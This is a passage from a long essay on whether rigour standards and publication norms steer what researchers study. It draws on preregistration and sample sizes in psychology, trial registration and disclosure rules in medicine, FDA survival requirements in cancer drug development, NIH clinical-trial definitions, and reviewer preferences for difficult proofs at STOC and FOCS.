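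Fears of narrowing would be exaggerated if many researchers did as Pepinsky did, keeping a large question and claiming less about the answer. Torreblanca and colleagues' data suggest that few did. Purely descriptive papers remained a steady share of quantitative work. Over the period, 89% of the papers that tried to explain something made an explicit causal claim, though only 29% used a design-based method. The coding was generous, since it counted words such as "influence" and "affect" as causal claims. It also can't detect whether non-causal research got better, which is what Pepinsky most hopes for.

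*Theory before method* (2026), an article in the *International Political Science Review*, argues that the discipline should value several methods. In its view, the shift towards causal designs rests on a flawed premise and increasingly marginalises qualitative and observational research. The publication figures support the claim of marginalisation for the top journals but contradict it for the discipline as a whole, where both kinds of work have grown in volume.

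Torreblanca and colleagues also favour pluralism and hope for a division of labour, in which qualitative, historical and descriptive researchers do what causal designs can't. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument suggests that this could work if each group were judged by its own standard. But the groups compete for the same jobs. American universities produced 989 new PhDs in political science and public policy in 2024, and there are only 600 to 700 tenure-track posts a year. A hiring committee that judges candidates by their publications in the top 20 journals will mostly choose people who do quantitative work.

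## Did preregistration and larger samples change what psychologists study?

Political scientists met a stricter standard largely with survey experiments, the cheapest design that satisfied it. After 2011, social psychology journals began to expect larger samples, and researchers similarly turned to online questionnaires, which can reach hundreds of people in a day. Preregistration has probably had less effect on what psychologists study, because most of them still publish without it.

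### Why psychologists tightened their standards

In 2011 the most prestigious journal in social psychology published nine experiments by Daryl Bem that seemed to show future events can influence people. In one, participants were better at recalling words they rehearsed only after the recall test. Few psychologists believed the result, but Bem had used the field's ordinary methods. Psychologists began to wonder what else those methods could appear to prove. *Psychology's Renaissance* (Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn, 2018) describes this and other shocks of the period, including Diederik Stapel's confession that he had invented data for decades.

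The same three psychologists had shown in 2011 how an honest researcher could get false results. They simulated 15,000 experiments, each comparing two groups of 20 people with no real difference between them. Psychologists usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time, so about 5% of these experiments should have given a false positive. If the researcher measured two outcomes and reported whichever was significant, the rate rose to 9.5%. Testing once, adding ten people to each group and testing again gave a rate of 7.7%. A researcher who was willing to do both, and also to drop one of three conditions or adjust for gender, got a false positive 61% of the time.

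Psychologists use the term p-hacking for trying different analyses and reporting the ones that give significant results. In one survey, about 65% of the psychologists who responded admitted leaving out an outcome they had measured. Leamer had complained of much the same practice among economists in 1983. Nelson and colleagues suspect that such warnings had little effect because nobody had shown how serious the problem was or offered a practical remedy.

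### Plans recorded in advance

Preregistration is one remedy. Before collecting data, a researcher records her hypotheses, sample size, exclusion rules and planned analysis in a registry that dates the entry. Afterwards she reports the planned analysis and labels anything else as exploratory. She can still try twenty analyses, but readers can check which one she planned.

A Registered Report also moves peer review to before the study. The author submits the question, theory, methods and analysis plan, and reviewers can ask for changes while she can still make them. If they are satisfied, the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the results. She then registers the plan, collects the data and submits the finished paper. The reviewers check that she followed the plan and that her conclusions fit the evidence. They can't reject the paper for dull results or for new doubts about the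 method. The *European Journal of Parapsychology*, which covered the same field as Bem's paper, used this format from 1976 to 1992, before two mainstream journals proposed it in 2012.

In Ellison's model, referees see a paper after its main idea is fixed, when the author can only polish it. Reviewers of a Registered Report see the question before the study is run, so they can reject a trivial one. The format could therefore give the importance of the question more weight than ordinary review does.

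Medical journals began requiring registration of clinical trials in 2005, but psychology journals have mostly just encouraged it. Some print a badge on preregistered papers, and others offer Registered Reports. The word "preregistration", in this sense, first appeared in the journal *Psychological Science* in January 2014, according to the blog Data Colada. Hardwicke and colleagues (2024), in *Prevalence of Transparent Research Practices in Psychology*, checked 400 articles from 2022 by hand. They found a preregistration for 7% of articles across the discipline and 14% in prominent journals, compared with 3% across the discipline in 2014–17. At universities in Germany, Austria, Switzerland and Luxembourg, the share of psychologists' empirical articles that linked to a preregistration rose from 5% in 2020 to 12% in 2023.

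Surveys find higher rates of preregistration. *Open Science Practices in Five Leading Journals in the Organizational Sciences* cites a poll in which about half of psychologists said they had preregistered hypotheses. Both figures could be right, since the poll counts anyone who has preregistered even once.

Registered Reports are rarer. By about 2021, more than 300 journals across the sciences offered them, but only 94 had published any, 591 in total. Early-career researchers seem keener on them. At the journal *Cortex*, doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers were first authors on 78% of submitted Registered Reports, compared with 67% of a comparison group of ordinary articles. This fits the idea that people who haven't settled on a way of working adopt new standards first.

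Leading social psychology journals introduced new sample-size requirements between 2012 and 2015, which made larger samples harder to avoid than preregistration. If either reform changed what psychologists study, larger samples are more likely to have done so.

### What larger samples cost

A study's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. To have an 80% chance in a simple comparison of two groups, a researcher needs roughly this many people in each:

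n = 16 ÷ d²

Here d is the true difference between the groups, measured in standard deviations. Detecting a medium-sized difference of 0.5 requires 64 people per group, and detecting a small one of 0.2 requires 400. If it takes half an hour to observe each person in a laboratory, the first study takes 64 hours and the second takes 400. With an online questionnaire, the researcher must pay more participants but does little extra work.

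Sassenberg and Ditrich (2019), in *Research in Social Psychology Changed Between 2011 and 2016*, predicted that psychologists would offset the extra resources needed for larger samples by choosing methods that required fewer resources. Students who didn't know the prediction coded 1,300 studies from 466 articles in four leading social psychology journals. Sassenberg and Ditrich originally planned to compare 2011 with 2016, but added 2009 and 2018 for two of the journals after reviewers objected that the two chosen years might be unusual.

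| | 2009 | 2011 | 2016 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average participants per study | 117 | 120 | 179 | 195 |
| Studies conducted entirely online | 6.0% | 11.4% | 43.9% | 49.8% |
| Studies using only self-reports | 46.1% | 38.8% | 58.5% | 68.0% |
| Average studies per article | 2.22 | 2.55 | 3.15 | 3.48 |

Any sample above 500 counts as 500 in the averages, so that a few very large studies don't distort them. The columns for 2009 and 2018 cover only the two journals, so they are best compared with each other.

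As samples grew, authors also put more studies in each article, although including fewer would have made the larger samples easier to collect. Multiplying the average sample size by the average number of studies suggests that an article in those two journals had roughly 260 participants in 2009 and 680 in 2018. Sassenberg and Ditrich note that top journals are more likely to reject articles with fewer studies. Researchers were therefore trying to run larger studies while still reporting many of them, and an online questionnaire is an obvious way to do both.

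Differences between journals also suggest that the new requirements mattered. The *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* did not explicitly stress statistical power in its guidelines until 2016. Its reliance on self-reports didn't change between 2011 and 2016, while that of the other three journals increased. By 2018 it had mostly caught up. This is the pattern expected under the dose test, but Sassenberg and Ditrich chose this journal for the extra years because it had changed least, and an unusually low figure in 2016 would probably have risen by 2018 anyway.

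They also acknowledge two rival explanations. Online panels became easier to use and more acceptable over the same years, regardless of what journals required. Psychologists may also have lost faith in behavioural measures after some famous results failed to replicate. In one of the original experiments, people had appeared to walk more slowly after researchers made them think about old age.

Giving up other measures isn't always a loss. Sassenberg and Ditrich classed reaction times as an alternative to self-report, and some psychologists use them to infer attitudes that people may not admit to. *Self-report measures outperform implicit tools in assessing thoughts and feelings* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports an argument by Olivier Corneille and Bertram Gawronski that asking people directly works better than such indirect measures. If they are right, a psychologist who replaced a reaction-time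 task with a questionnaire could answer the same question better. But asking people whether they would help an injured stranger can't establish whether they will.

### An older retreat from behaviour

Psychologists were complaining about the loss of observed behaviour well before the reforms. Baumeister, Vohs and Funder (2007), in *Psychology as the Science of Self-Reports and Finger Movements*, looked through the January 2006 issue of the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Almost all the outcomes in its 38 studies were ratings. The closest thing to observed behaviour was participants' choice, in one study, of which of two people would interview them.

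They then coded 304 studies from five years between 1966 and 2006. They counted a study as behavioural if any part of it involved directly observing behaviour, even if participants only took a test and received feedback. About half the studies qualified in 1966. The share rose in 1976, had fallen sharply by 1986 and kept falling. Simon and Wilder (2022) compared all the empirical articles in the same journal from 1982 and 2016 and also found more self-report and less observation of behaviour. Comparing two years so far apart doesn't show when the change happened, but the earlier counts suggest that much of it came long before 2011.

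The new sample-size rules therefore can't have started the decline, though they may have sped it up. The studies don't form a single trend, because Baumeister and colleagues looked for behaviour, while Sassenberg and Ditrich looked for anything other than self-report, including memory tests and physiological measures. Simon and Wilder, and Sassenberg and Ditrich, left out studies of existing data, so both counts would have missed the later work of a psychologist who switched from watching people in a laboratory to studying records of what they had done.

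An earlier publication norm may have caused part of the decline. Baumeister and colleagues attribute the decline to psychologists' growing interest in mental processes, stricter ethics boards, and a change of editorial policy around the early 1980s, when the journal began to favour articles with several studies. Like preregistration and larger samples, that policy was a standard of rigour. Handing out three questionnaires is much easier than staging and recording three encounters between people, and a failed behavioural study wastes more time and money.

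One of the three authors had also edited personality journals and tried very hard to accept any article that measured behaviour directly, but received few. The policy was not advertised, so researchers had no reason to expect a better chance of acceptance, and presumably most had dropped such projects long before they had anything to submit.

### Which questions became harder to ask

Larger samples are especially hard to collect for research on groups. If a psychologist compares teams of four, each team counts as one observation, so a study with 64 teams in each of two conditions needs 512 people, and each team's members have to come at the same time. In research on infants, a parent has to bring each child. To study how people change over ten years, researchers have to wait that long and keep track of participants who move house or lose interest.

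Sassenberg and Ditrich worry that such areas could die out. They cite research on small groups, which had almost disappeared from social psychology by about 1990, partly because of its cost. Cost can evidently contribute to the decline of a line of research, but this decline came two decades before the reforms.

In *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?*, Bogdan (2025) used a computer program to extract p-values from 240,355 psychology articles published between 2004 and 2024. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as large as the one observed if no real effect exists. Bogdan calculated how many of the significant results were "fragile", with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05. These are suspect because p-hacking tends to produce p-values just under 0.05. In an earlier set of 103 replication attempts, 74% of findings with p-values of 0.005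 or below replicated, compared with 28% of those with higher p-values.

The share of fragile results fell in every branch of psychology. Overall, it dropped from 32% before the reforms to about 26% in 2024, roughly what studies with 80% power would produce. Bogdan reports in *How Psychological Study Results Have Changed Since the Replication Crisis Began*, a summary for the Association for Psychological Science, that the median sample in social psychology grew from 80–100 people to about 250. Samples in cognitive, developmental and clinical psychology are 50–100% larger than a decade ago. Psychologists who study children and patients have so far raised their standards without abandoning these groups, though some may have chosen easier questions about them.

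Bogdan also found that weak results were more common near words such as "infant", "intervention" and "cortisol", a stress hormone. Words associated with strong results mostly described methods, such as "multivariate". Researchers at the highest-ranked universities published slightly weaker results, and their choice of topics and methods seemed to explain about two thirds of the difference. These researchers did more research on patients, hormones and memory, and more studies that lasted several days.

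Recent articles with few fragile results receive 22% more citations than articles with mostly fragile ones. They also tend to appear in better journals, whereas in the early 2000s the better journals published the weaker results. A psychologist with an expensive question may therefore pay more for each result and get less credit for it, unless her university can afford a large study. Bogdan's word lists show which subjects are most exposed to this pressure. Someone would have to track those subjects over time, as researchers have done in political science, to find out whether psychologists are abandoning them.

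### What Registered Reports test

In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 Registered Reports with 152 ordinary psychology articles. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the Registered Reports. Scheel and colleagues think less bias is a plausible reason for the difference, but the Registered Reports may also have addressed different questions.

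Many Registered Reports repeated earlier studies. Among 359 from psychology and other fields, 48% included at least one replication, and 29% included a direct replication of someone else's study. One reason is that the format began with replications. *Registered Reports*, by Nosek and Lakens, describes a special issue whose editors asked in 2013 for proposals to replicate published studies in social psychology. Replication changes the question from whether a new idea is true to whether an old result was. This was probably a change for the better, given how many old results were doubtful.

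Replications don't seem to explain most of the gap that Scheel and colleagues found. Suppose half of their 71 reports were replications and these succeeded 39% of the time, as they did in a large project that repeated 100 psychology findings. To bring the overall figure to 44%, the other half must have succeeded about 49% of the time:

0.5 × 39% + 0.5 × 49% = 44%

That is still far below 96%. The rest of the gap could come from less bias or from bolder hypotheses, because an author whose paper is already accepted can test a prediction that may well fail without risking rejection. Ordinary preregistration doesn't guarantee publication. Among 193 preregistered psychology studies, positive results were about as common as in 193 similar studies without preregistration, though the preregistered ones typically had larger samples.

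Courtney Soderberg and colleagues came closer to measuring importance. They asked 353 scientists to rate Registered Reports and ordinary papers on 19 qualities, including importance, novelty and rigour. Registered Reports scored much higher on rigour and were statistically indistinguishable from the other papers on novelty and creativity. The Center for Open Science's *Initial Evidence That Registered Reports Are Associated With Greater Research Rigor* explains that the ordinary papers came from the same lead authors and the same journals at around the same time. This rules out the explanation that better researchers prefer the format, though they may still save it for particular projects. Soderberg called the evidence preliminary.

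### The dispute over exploration

Critics of preregistration argue that it suits some kinds of research much better than others. A psychologist testing one prediction with one measure can write a plan in an afternoon, but one who plans to record families at dinner for a month and look for patterns has little to specify in advance. If reviewers come to trust preregistered work more, open-ended studies will become riskier for a career and tests of specific predictions will become safer.

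Szollosi and colleagues (2020) argue in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* that a statistical test is informative only if it closely reflects a theory, and that recording the test in advance does little to improve a poor theory. A field could therefore preregister every study and still learn little.

Economists who run field experiments have their own version of preregistration, called a pre-analysis plan, which can be very detailed. Each yes-or-no decision that depends on the data doubles the number of cases to plan for, so five such decisions produce 32. *In Praise of Moderation* (2020), by Duflo and colleagues, argued that a short registration is usually enough. It warned that if referees insist that researchers follow a detailed plan strictly, or discount whatever wasn't in it, some experiments may never take place and interesting observations may go unreported. The warning carries some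 weight because Duflo, a leader of the movement for randomised trials, is unlikely to object to rigour itself.

Supporters reply that researchers can explore as much as they like if they label it, and 72% of the 359 Registered Reports did include some exploratory analysis. About half of that exploration went beyond following up the planned tests. But the journals had accepted those papers for their planned tests, not for the exploration. The family-dinner psychologist needs a journal that will publish exploration by itself, and reviewers who don't treat the label as an admission of weakness.

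Preregistration is still too uncommon to have reduced exploratory research much in psychology as a whole. The critics' argument is mainly a reason to be careful about making preregistration compulsory.

Maziarz, in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, suggests that preregistration could also tempt researchers towards contrarian claims. A researcher might try several analyses in private, then preregister one that contradicts the existing literature, because a surprising result has a better chance at a good journal. Maziarz, a philosopher, is arguing from incentives and doesn't measure how often this happens. The temptation should be weaker in a Registered Report, where the journal has promised to publish even an unsurprising result.

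## What did trial registration and evidence rules do to medical research?

Most psychologists can still publish without recording their plans in advance, but doctors who run clinical trials have had much less choice since 2005. Medicine's rules have start dates and written definitions of what they cover, so their effects should be easier to detect. After registration began, large heart trials reported far fewer successes, and later disclosure rules seem to have changed which drugs companies kept testing. The best evidence that a standard of proof affects which questions people study comes from cancer research, where the US drug regulator usually wants proof that a new drug helps patients live longer.

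### The registration rules

*Clinical trial registration* (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2004) announced that a group of leading medical journals would stop considering unregistered trials. Its authors included the editors of *JAMA*, *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Trials that began recruiting on or after 1 July 2005 had to be entered in a free public registry before the first patient enrolled. Trials already under way had until 13 September 2005 to register.

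In a follow-up, *Update on Trials Registration* (2005), the editors listed 20 items that every entry had to contain. These items included the treatment, the planned number of patients and the primary outcome, which is the main thing the trial will measure. As with preregistration in psychology, recording the primary outcome lets readers spot a later change to it. Some drug companies had been entering "investigational drug" in the field for the drug's name, and the editors said they would reject such entries.

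The journal editors required registration for trials meant to change how doctors treat patients, but exempted phase 1 trials, which test a drug's safety and how the body handles it. Some trials fell between these groups, such as those that investigate the biology of a disease or provide preliminary data for a larger trial. The editors conceded that requiring registration of these trials "might slow the forces that drive innovation", so for the first two years each journal would decide case by case whether to consider an unregistered one.

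In 2007 the US Congress went beyond registration and required sponsors to report trial results. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Mandated Disclosure of Clinical Trials Ignored*, sponsors of most phase 2 and 3 drug trials, which test whether a drug works, had to post results within a year of finishing or risk a penalty of $10,000 a day. Many ignored the law, companies more often than public institutions. A 2017 regulation, the Final Rule, clarified and widened the requirement.

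Only the editors' rule is a publication norm. A company that never intends to publish can ignore it, but the law still requires the company to post its results.

### Fewer successful heart trials

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government agency, funded all of the trials, and each cost more than $500,000 a year. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials were registered before publication, while none of the earlier ones were.

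The obvious explanation is that investigators could no longer pick the best result after seeing the data. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart health. If investigators had been able to make that measure the primary outcome, about half of the later trials could have reported a success, close to the earlier rate.

However, every trial published after 2000 had registered, so Kaplan and Irvin could not separate the effect of registration from other changes around that time. They ruled out some alternatives. For example, the later trials compared drugs with placebos about as often as the earlier ones, so a shift toward testing against existing drugs doesn't explain the drop. But ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to improve outcomes, and the institute had become more involved in running trials. Kaplan and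 Irvin say that their design can't show what caused the drop.

The trials also differed in what they measured. Grouping them by the primary outcome that Kaplan and Irvin list for each gives a rough check:

| Primary outcome | Benefit, published before 2000 | Benefit, published from 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Illness or death | 7 of 14 | 1 of 21 |
| Something else, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery | 10 of 16 | 1 of 4 |
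| All trials | 17 of 30 | 2 of 25 |

Later trials were much more likely to measure illness or death, which are harder to change than blood pressure. But the success rate fell sharply even among trials that measured illness or death, so the change in what trials measured doesn't explain the whole drop.

Registration can't have caused most of the shift towards illness and death. Eighteen of the 25 later trials had started before 2000, so their investigators had chosen their questions before registration became a routine requirement. Kaplan and Irvin's finding concerns the trials' results and doesn't show that registration led anyone to choose a different question.

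The late registrations also weaken the case that registration caused the drop in successes. Kaplan and Irvin checked only that a trial had been registered before publication, and many of these trials must have been registered years after they began.

### Which drug trials companies started

Two groups of economists have studied whether disclosure rules affected companies' decisions to start or continue trials. In *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation*, Hsu, Lee and colleagues (2024) followed 6,537 drug projects at 1,056 companies from 2002 to 2012 to measure the effect of the 2007 law. They used the journal editors' rule to build a comparison group. University researchers want to publish, so many had been registering their trials since the editors' announcement. In diseases that universities studied heavily, companies could therefore already learn a good deal about others' trials before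 2007. The law should have made the most difference in diseases where companies ran nearly all the trials.

Hsu and colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare changes in diseases that companies dominated with changes in other diseases. After 2007, companies abandoned more projects and started fewer new ones in the diseases they dominated. An increase of one standard deviation in companies' share of trials was associated with about 5% more abandoned projects and 6.5% fewer new phase 2 and phase 3 projects.

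The likely reason is that companies learned from each other's failures. Before the law, a company was less likely to drop a drug when its rivals dropped theirs, presumably because it expected less competition. After the law, details of failed trials became public, and rivals' failures made companies more likely to drop their own drugs. This response came mostly from companies with weaker records of moving drugs through trials.

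This is better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, though the financial crisis began soon after the law and might have hit some diseases harder than others. The researchers checked for this and found similar results. They also found that companies abandoned slightly more phase 2 projects from 2004 onward, which they attributed to the editors' rule. This trend is the study's closest evidence for an effect of the publication norm itself, but it has no comparison group.

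Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues studied the 2017 rule in *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*. Companies posted results within two years for 75% of unsuccessful phase 2 trials, up from 60%. But trials also slowed down. The median phase 2 trial took about 900 days, up from 700, and the share of phase 1 trials followed by another trial within a year fell from nearly 70% to below 50%.

Most of this evidence is before-and-after comparison, and rising costs could also have slowed trials. A more specific result is that, from 2017 on, companies were less likely to start a phase 2 trial when many related trials had finished but their results had not yet been reported. This suggests that companies were waiting for their rivals' results.

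Companies in both studies changed their plans because they had, or expected to have, more information. Neither study shows that they chose easier questions because harder ones couldn't meet a standard. Dropping a drug after a similar one fails may be what patients would want, but if every company waits for another's results, nobody runs the first trial. Hsu and colleagues found fewer reports of serious side effects from the drugs most affected by the law, but estimated that patients lost years of healthy life because of the missing projects.

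### Why companies rarely test drugs to prevent cancer

To sell a new cancer drug in the United States, a company has to convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective. For most cancers, "effective" has usually meant that patients live longer. This standard takes much longer to meet when patients are healthier, because investigators have to wait for enough of them to die.

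*Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) compares two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. A private company funded a three-year trial of a treatment for cancer that had spread through the body, which has a five-year survival rate of about 20%. The US National Cancer Institute funded an 18-year trial of a treatment for cancer that had not spread, which has a five-year survival rate of about 80%.

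Patents make the delay more expensive. A US patent lasts 20 years, and drug companies usually apply when they discover a compound, before they begin selling it. If the trial starts straight away, a three-year trial leaves 17 years of protected sales and an 18-year trial leaves two. A 1984 law restores up to five years of patent time for some drugs, which reduces the gap but doesn't eliminate it.

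In a simplified version of Budish and colleagues' model, a company's expected return is

p × π × (δ^c + δ^(c+1) + … + δ^19)

In this formula, p is the chance that the drug works, π is the yearly profit while the patent lasts, c is the number of years before sales begin, and δ is what a dollar next year is worth today. If δ is 0.9, the sum in brackets is about 6.1 when c is 3 and about 0.29 when c is 18, so the 3-year project is worth about 21 times as much to the company.

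Patients also gain more from a drug that arrives sooner, but they go on benefiting after the patent expires. If the drug stays useful indefinitely, the sum of its benefits to society is 7.3 for the quick project and 1.5 for the slow one, so society should prefer the quick project by about five to one, other things being equal. If the slow project helped patients eight times as much each year, it would be better for society, but a company would still choose the quick one even if its profits from the slow one also rose eightfold. The distortion is worse if managers are more impatient than society.

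Budish and colleagues matched patients' survival rates with a US registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011. They counted nearly 12,000 trials for cancers that had spread through the body and about 6,000 for cancers that had not spread at all. More than 17,000 trials enrolled patients whose cancer had come back, but only about 500 aimed to prevent cancer. Across 201 patient groups defined by cancer type and stage, a five-year survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8.7% fewer trials.

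Adjusting for the years of life lost to each cancer, an outside measure of importance, barely changed this pattern. But early-stage cancer might get fewer trials because scientists have fewer promising ideas for treating it.

### What happened when a quicker measure was available

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about, as blood pressure does for heart attacks and strokes. In leukaemia and lymphoma, the FDA has accepted evidence from blood cell counts and bone marrow, which doctors can check long before they know how long patients will live. If the length of trials is what deters companies, it should not have deterred them from studying these blood cancers.

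At the same survival rate, blood cancers had more than twice as many trials as other cancers. Trials became rarer as survival lengthened, except for blood cancers, where they became, if anything, more common.

Among cancers that kill patients quickly, where a surrogate endpoint saves little time, Budish and colleagues found about as many trials for blood cancers as for others. If blood cancers attracted more trials because they were easier to study, they should have had more here too. This is the strongest part of their evidence, but it isn't an experiment. The comparison would be misleading if scientists happened to have better ideas only for the blood cancers that patients survive longest.

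The six drugs and vaccines that the FDA had approved to prevent cancer fit the same account. Four relied on surrogates; the cervical cancer vaccines, for example, had to prevent infection with the virus that causes the disease. The other two relied mainly on publicly funded trials, so no company had developed a preventive drug on its own without a surrogate.

Publicly funded trials also became rarer as survival lengthened, falling by 8.6% for each 10-percentage-point increase in the survival rate. Privately funded trials fell by a further 4.4%. Some of the public decline may come from government scientists testing drugs that companies had already developed. Even so, funders with no patent at stake also seem to avoid questions that take a long time to answer.

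Budish and colleagues estimate that if trials for other cancers had been as short as those for blood cancers, Americans diagnosed in 2003 would have gained about 890,000 years of life. The estimate is very rough, and their plausible range for the dollar value of those years ran from $7 billion to $172 billion. The estimate also includes the benefit of getting drugs sooner, which would exist even if companies had the right incentives.

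Relying on a bad surrogate outcome can harm patients. Levels of the protein PSA rise with prostate cancer, but a drug that lowers PSA may not help anyone live longer. One of the heart trials in Kaplan and Irvin's sample, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, tested drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Doctors had hoped the drugs would prevent sudden deaths, but patients who took them died at a higher rate than those who did not.

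Good surrogates can take decades to find. The Framingham Heart Study, a long US government project, identified high blood pressure and cholesterol as major risks for heart disease. Later trials helped confirm them as surrogates, and companies used them to win approval for most modern heart drugs. No single company had much reason to pay for such a study, because its competitors would also have benefited.

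### What carries over to journals

The FDA's demand for survival evidence is a regulatory standard, not a publication norm. It determines whether a company can sell a drug, but a researcher can publish a respectable paper about early-stage cancer without meeting it. Budish and colleagues compared questions that the standard affected to different degrees, but they did not study a field before and after its standard changed, so they applied the dose test but not the timing test.

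The effect is probably not the same size for academics, who have no patents running out. But the publicly funded trials suggest that the mechanism doesn't depend on patents alone. A researcher with five or six years to earn tenure also has a deadline, and a journal that demands long-term outcomes would make some questions nearly impossible for her to study. If reviewers accepted a valid quicker measure, she could study those questions without the journal lowering its standard of proof.

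### Clinical-trial rules for basic research

In 2014 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of medical research, widened its definition of a clinical trial. The new definition covered any study that assigns people to an intervention to see how it affects a "health-related biomedical or behavioral" outcome. That could include a psychology experiment on attention in which volunteers memorise words in a quiet or noisy room, even though it doesn't test a treatment.

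Such a study then had to follow rules written for trials of treatments, including registering the study and reporting its results on the same public website. Many projects that "don't seem like traditional clinical trials" met the definition, according to Northeastern University's *NIH Policy Update* (2026). The American Educational Research Association's *NIH Basic Experimental Studies Involving Humans No Longer Classified as Clinical Trials* (2026) notes that they included some education research.

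NIH had a reasonable case for the wider definition, because it wanted the results of all the human research it paid for to become public quickly, and a basic study can go unreported as easily as a drug trial. But researchers registering a trial are asked for a primary outcome and a comparison between treatments, and a scientist exploring how memory works may not have either in the usual sense. The journal editors had anticipated a similar problem in 2005, when they allowed trials about the biology of disease to go unregistered.

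NIH relaxed its clinical trial rules in stages. SRA International's *NIH Clinical Trial Reforms and the Evolving Research Transparency Landscape* (2026) lists notices that delayed enforcement for basic studies in 2018 and offered more flexibility on registration and reporting in 2025. In January 2026, NIH announced in *Basic Experimental Studies in Humans (BESH) Will No Longer Be Considered Clinical* (2026) that basic studies would no longer count as clinical trials, starting with grant applications due on or after 25 May. An outcome now counts as health-related only if it could directly advance health.

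NIH said it wanted to reduce paperwork, and that its policies on sharing results had changed since 2014. It didn't claim that the rules had led scientists to abandon basic questions. Some may have, but registering a memory experiment takes hours or days, whereas proving that a drug prevents cancer deaths can take decades. If the rules did redirect basic research, the effect was probably much smaller than in cancer trials.

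## Did the demand for hard proofs steer theoretical computer science?

Doctors and psychologists tightened their standards to make findings more believable. Theoretical computer scientists, who study what computers can and can't do efficiently, support their claims with mathematical proofs, and a correct one-page proof is as convincing as a correct eighty-page one. Yet many of them have complained that reviewers prefer longer proofs. If so, the field has been rewarding *technical difficulty*, meaning how hard a proof was to find. This publication norm differs from a rigour standard because it gives readers no extra reason to believe the result.

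Several leading theorists have said that reviewers demanded hard proofs, but the limited quantitative evidence doesn't show that this changed which problems the field studied. Since the autumn of 2026, AI systems have been producing difficult proofs by the hundred, so reviewers may soon be unable to infer much about a paper or its author from the difficulty of its proofs.

### Ten theorists complain

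Theoretical computer scientists build their reputations mainly at two annual conferences, STOC (the Symposium on Theory of Computing) and FOCS (Foundations of Computer Science). A program committee of experts chooses each conference's papers on a deadline. STOC accepted 80 of 325 submissions in 2008 (Lee, 2008, *STOC Business Meeting, Part I*).

In March 2008 ten prominent theorists published a short protest, *On evaluating conceptual contributions* (Aaronson, Borodin et al. 2008). They thought program committees were increasingly judging papers on technique much more than ideas, and treating simplicity as a drawback. They called a contribution conceptual if it could be explained briefly, with hardly any notation, and still changed how others saw a subject. It might be a new problem, a new way of modelling an old one, or a connection nobody had noticed.

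They thought such contributions suffer because a good idea seems obvious once someone has explained it. They proposed a mild remedy: committees should make a conscious effort to notice ideas, and when a reviewer calls one obvious, a colleague should ask, "was it obvious to you before reading this article?"

The best-known example of a rejected paper is the one by Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff that introduced zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In the comments on Aaronson's blog post *Statement on conceptual contributions in theory*, Oded Goldreich, one of the statement's ten signers, recalled that committees in the 1980s had rejected the paper three times "with no good reason at all". Paul Beame, who had seen the drafts as a graduate student, remembered that the rejected versions lacked an important part of the final definition.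 Goldreich replied that the basic concepts had been there from the start.

Even if Goldreich is right, the example is weak support for the protest because it predates the supposed decline. He accepted that committees had always missed new ideas, but thought they used to worry about such mistakes and try to avoid them, and had become indifferent by 2008. Such a change in attitude is hard to document, and Salil Vadhan, another signer, conceded in the same discussion that the group had impressions but no statistics.

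### Why difficulty might win

A year later, in *What's wrong with STOC/FOCS?*, Goldreich (2009) offered an explanation. He thought theorists had come to treat the two conferences as a competition. They talked more about whose paper "got in" and less about what the papers contained, and the conferences had begun giving best paper awards. Reviewers who have to rank papers must defend their judgments to the rest of the committee, and difficulty is easier to assess and argue about than the importance of an idea. This is much like Holmstrom and Milgrom's point about paying teachers for test scores.

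Goldreich's evidence was the reviews he had seen. In almost all of them, he wrote, the reviewers discussed how novel and difficult the technique was and showed no interest in the paper's message. He also wrote that committees often accepted papers he would grade roughly 6 or 7 for difficulty and 3 or 4 for ideas, but rarely accepted papers he would grade 7 for ideas and 4 for difficulty.

These grades imply something about the weights, if reviewers add the two up as they do in Ellison's model. Let *w* be the weight on ideas, and use the middle of each range. The difficult paper beats the interesting one when

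3.5w + 6.5(1 − w) > 7w + 4(1 − w)

which is true whenever w is below about 0.42. A committee that gave ideas 40% of the weight would therefore produce the pattern Goldreich described. Its members could honestly say that they cared about ideas, and he could honestly say that ideas rarely got a paper in.

Michael Mitzenmacher, commenting on Aaronson's post, said that several of his own papers were more interesting for their concept than for their mathematics, and that he generally avoided sending such papers to STOC or FOCS. He still wrote them, so in his case the norm changed where the work appeared but not what he worked on.

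Fortnow (2008), in *The Week Ahead*, thought that nobody seriously opposed papers with important ideas. But STOC and FOCS could accept only a fraction of the strong papers they received, and strong technical papers are much easier to recognise than strong conceptual ones. Piotr, a commenter on Aaronson's blog, made the same argument in terms of risk. A paper that solves a known open problem is a safe choice, whereas one that proposes a new model may become a classic but is more likely to lead nowhere. Submissions had risen sharply over ten years while the number of places had stayed level or fallen, so committees were avoiding risk.

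If Fortnow and Piotr are right, the bias could have grown without anyone changing their view of what makes a good paper. Their explanation also suggests a different remedy, which is for the conferences to accept more papers. Piotr wanted this, and Aaronson agreed. Vadhan disagreed because a bigger program would mean parallel sessions, and theorists would hear fewer talks from outside their own speciality.

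### What authors gave as their reasons

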